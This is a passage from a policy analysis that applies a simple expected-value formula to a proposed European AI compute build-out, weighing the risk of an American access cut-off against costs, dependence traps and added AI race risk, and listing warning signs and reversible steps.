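| *q* is 0.1 | 3 | 5 | None |

If the leverage has only a one-in-ten chance of working, the programme is not worth pursuing even if it adds nothing to the race. A large and likely danger is therefore not enough to justify it.

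The disaster term can easily outweigh everything else. If a disaster would be ten times as bad as a cut-off, *D* is 1,000, and the programme may add at most 0.7 percentage points to the chance of disaster. If it would be a hundred times as bad, the limit is 0.07 points. Nobody can estimate *r* that precisely. The race models differ even on whether a smaller gap between developers makes them more or less careful.

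*r* can also be negative. If Europe used its leverage to obtain safety tests that reduced the chance of disaster by half a percentage point, the gain would be 5 with *D* at 1,000. That would justify the whole programme even if it never prevented a cut-off.

### What people disagree about

In much of the argument about Europe 2031, the two sides focus on different variables in this formula, which is one reason they often fail to address each other's points.

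Caudron thinks *p* is low because no superpower could use AI as a weapon without bringing down the world order it depends on. The American order of June 2026 is evidence that access can stop without any plan to use AI as a weapon. But the American order lasted less than three weeks and most users had a substitute, so it is better evidence of the chance of a brief interruption than of a damaging one.

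Kaltheuner and Negele disagree most clearly about *q*. Negele considers data centres in Europe a strong bargaining chip because Europe could in theory shut them down if it had physical access. Kaltheuner compares this to Europe's energy trade with Russia, which people once thought would make a conflict too expensive for Moscow. Her comparison is a good reason to lower *q*, but not to set it at zero, because the threat of losses may still deter a government in some cases.

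*L* depends partly on how quickly AI changes the economy. Juijn and colleagues, quoted in Science Business, expect AI to match or exceed the impact of the industrial revolution "in years rather than decades". Kaltheuner leans towards the view of the Princeton researchers Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor that AI is a "normal technology", which will spread slowly and unevenly, as earlier ones did. If that view is right, most of the European economy won't depend on frontier models by 2031, and losing access to them would do less damage. *L* also falls if substitutes are good, so the lag between open-weight and closed models is worth watching. If it grew from about three months now to a year, the case for paying for access would be much stronger.

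The dispute about *C* is partly about who pays. Negele says investors will put their money into compute anyway, and he wants more of it to go to Europe. He denies asking for public funds for the data centres, although the written proposal calls for both public and private capital. Kaltheuner replies that the public would still pay, through tax breaks and looser rules. The lower estimate for 15 per cent of the world's AI compute is $600 billion. If Europeans had to pay all of that, then with *p* and *q* as above, the spending would be worthwhile only if a cut-off would cost them more than $5 trillion, roughly a quarter of the EU's annual output.

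Critics such as Weiler, who fear that European data centres will speed up AI development, are arguing about *r*. Europe 2031 leaves out most possible disasters, which was reasonable for a story. As a case for a programme, it effectively sets *r* at zero without arguing for it.

### What the formula leaves out

The formula treats *L* as fixed, but a programme can increase it. Suppose the build-out makes European companies more dependent on American models, raising the loss from a cut-off from 100 to 150. Without the programme, the expected loss is 0.3 × 100, or 30. With it, the chance of a cut-off falls to 0.3 × 0.6, or 0.18, and the expected loss is 27. The programme therefore saves 3 but costs 5. On these numbers, it stops being worthwhile once it raises the loss from a cut-off by about 39 per cent, even if it has no effect on the race. Europe can fall into this dependence trap even if the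 leverage works.

The formula also leaves out the wealth that heavier use of AI would presumably bring Europe while access continued. Negele argues that compute would stay valuable even if models became cheap and interchangeable, because it determines how much a country can use them. Kaltheuner accepts that value would then move to the infrastructure, but American companies would own most of it. A government should therefore subtract from *C* only the ordinary benefits it expects to stay in Europe.

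A single *q* is also misleading because hosting data centres might prevent a complete cut-off but probably wouldn't prevent a gradual reduction. A government should calculate *p* × *q* × *L* separately for each threat and add up the results.

Finally, the formula assumes that Europe either builds everything now or builds nothing. Suppose officials think *q* is equally likely to be 0.4 or 0.1. They could spend the full 5 at once, for an average benefit of 7.5 and a net gain of 2.5. Or they could spend 1 on a first stage that reveals which number is right, and spend the other 4 only if it is 0.4, when the benefit would be 12. The average net gain would be 3, which is half of 12 − 4, minus the 1 spent on the first stage. If the full programme adds 2 in race risk, the average net gain falls to 0.5 for building at once and 2 for building in stages.

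*Radical Optionality* warns that delay carries its own risks, and the example shows how much delay is acceptable. If waiting reduces the benefit of 12 by more than 1, building at once is better. Including the race risk raises that limit from 1 to 3. A real first stage would also reveal less than the one in the example. For instance, a first contract with a company can't show whether Washington will let the company honour it.

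An article in Lawfare proposes a cheaper way to wait, which it calls "AI latency". Europe would keep enough skilled people, shared computers and data to build a "good enough" model quickly in a crisis, and would decide in advance what level of coercion or disruption would start the work. Europe would not have a frontier model, but it would avoid most of the cost of building one and most of the effect on the race. The plan works only if the people and chips are available when the crisis comes, so governments would have to rehearse it.

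### Signs of protection and signs of a trap

Once a programme is running, four questions show whether it is working as intended.

| Question | Sign of protection | Sign of a trap | What to do about a trap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Do guarantees survive a dispute? | Access continues on the same terms while governments quarrel about something else | Access becomes slower or dearer, or Washington ties it to an unrelated concession | Open no more sites, and move essential services to models that Europe can run itself |
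| Can customers change suppliers? | They can move a service within weeks, at a known cost | The move takes longer and costs more each year | Sign no more exclusive contracts, and pay for a second supplier before expanding |
| Does Europe drop rules without return? | Each concession buys a written commitment | Exemptions pile up and companies promise nothing new | Let the exemptions expire, and grant new ones only in exchange for something |
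| Does Europe ask for safety terms? | Contracts include testing or incident reports, even if weaker than Europe wanted | Negotiators ask only for access | Withhold money for the next stage until they ask |

A year without disputes is weak evidence that a guarantee works, because nobody has tested it. Small disputes over tariffs or food standards are more informative. During them, officials should watch whether access continues and whether the American companies with data centres in Europe lobby for it. Leicht's case for these deals depends on that lobbying, so if the companies stay silent, *q* is lower than the government assumed.

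A yearly drill would be better evidence that a ministry can switch suppliers than a clause in a contract. The ministry could run one of its services on another developer's model for a week and record what stopped working. It should change the cloud provider as well as the model. Kaltheuner gives the example of DeepL, a German translation company that trained its own models and ran them on European servers but recently made a deal with Amazon's cloud business, because that was the best way to serve customers worldwide. A ministry could switch from an American model to DeepL and still depend on an American cloud.

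A change to a European rule is a bad sign when officials justify it by the need to attract AI companies or please Washington. Governments could publish a list of such changes, with what Europe received for each. Other changes may be reasonable, and CFG itself recommends simplifying the EU's digital laws while keeping their protections.

Europe's record on safety terms so far is mostly speeches. Euronews' *Von der Leyen calls for pacing frontier AI models* (2026) reports that Commission President Ursula von der Leyen called in September for developers to pace their frontier models. A day later, Euronews' *Is curtailing AI an illusion for the EU* (2026) questioned whether the EU could act on this. The next contract with an American developer will be better evidence than another speech. If Europe asks for testing and the developer refuses, Europe at least learns how much leverage it has. If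 Europe never asks, it has no reason to expect the programme to make AI safer, and should assume that *r* is above zero.

Governments should agree on these responses before the programme starts. Negele and colleagues suggest triggers for faster decisions, such as AI systems that can work on their own for a month or widespread disruption of the labour market. Triggers for stopping are just as necessary, and ministers will find them much harder to agree on once thousands of jobs depend on the programme.

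### What Europe can undo

Europe can reverse some of these steps with little loss. It can cancel a data-centre zone that nobody has built on and offer the grid connection to a factory. Experts hired to test American models can test European ones instead. A coalition can add a safety term to its next contract, and a government can let a temporary exemption lapse.

A finished data centre is harder to undo, though its chips lose their value within a few years. Kaltheuner compares the build-out to "a quickly depreciating factory for someone else's cars". The dependence it creates can last longer than the machines, particularly if the staff who knew how to work without them have left. Publishing model weights is also permanent. Europe cannot take back a threat to withhold ASML's machines either, because other countries will have started looking for substitutes.

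It makes sense to take the cheap, reversible steps first and delay the others until the guarantees have held in at least one real dispute. Companies will charge more for a contract that Europe can leave early. In the staged example, the right to stop after the first stage is worth up to 0.5, or up to 1.5 if the full programme adds to the race.
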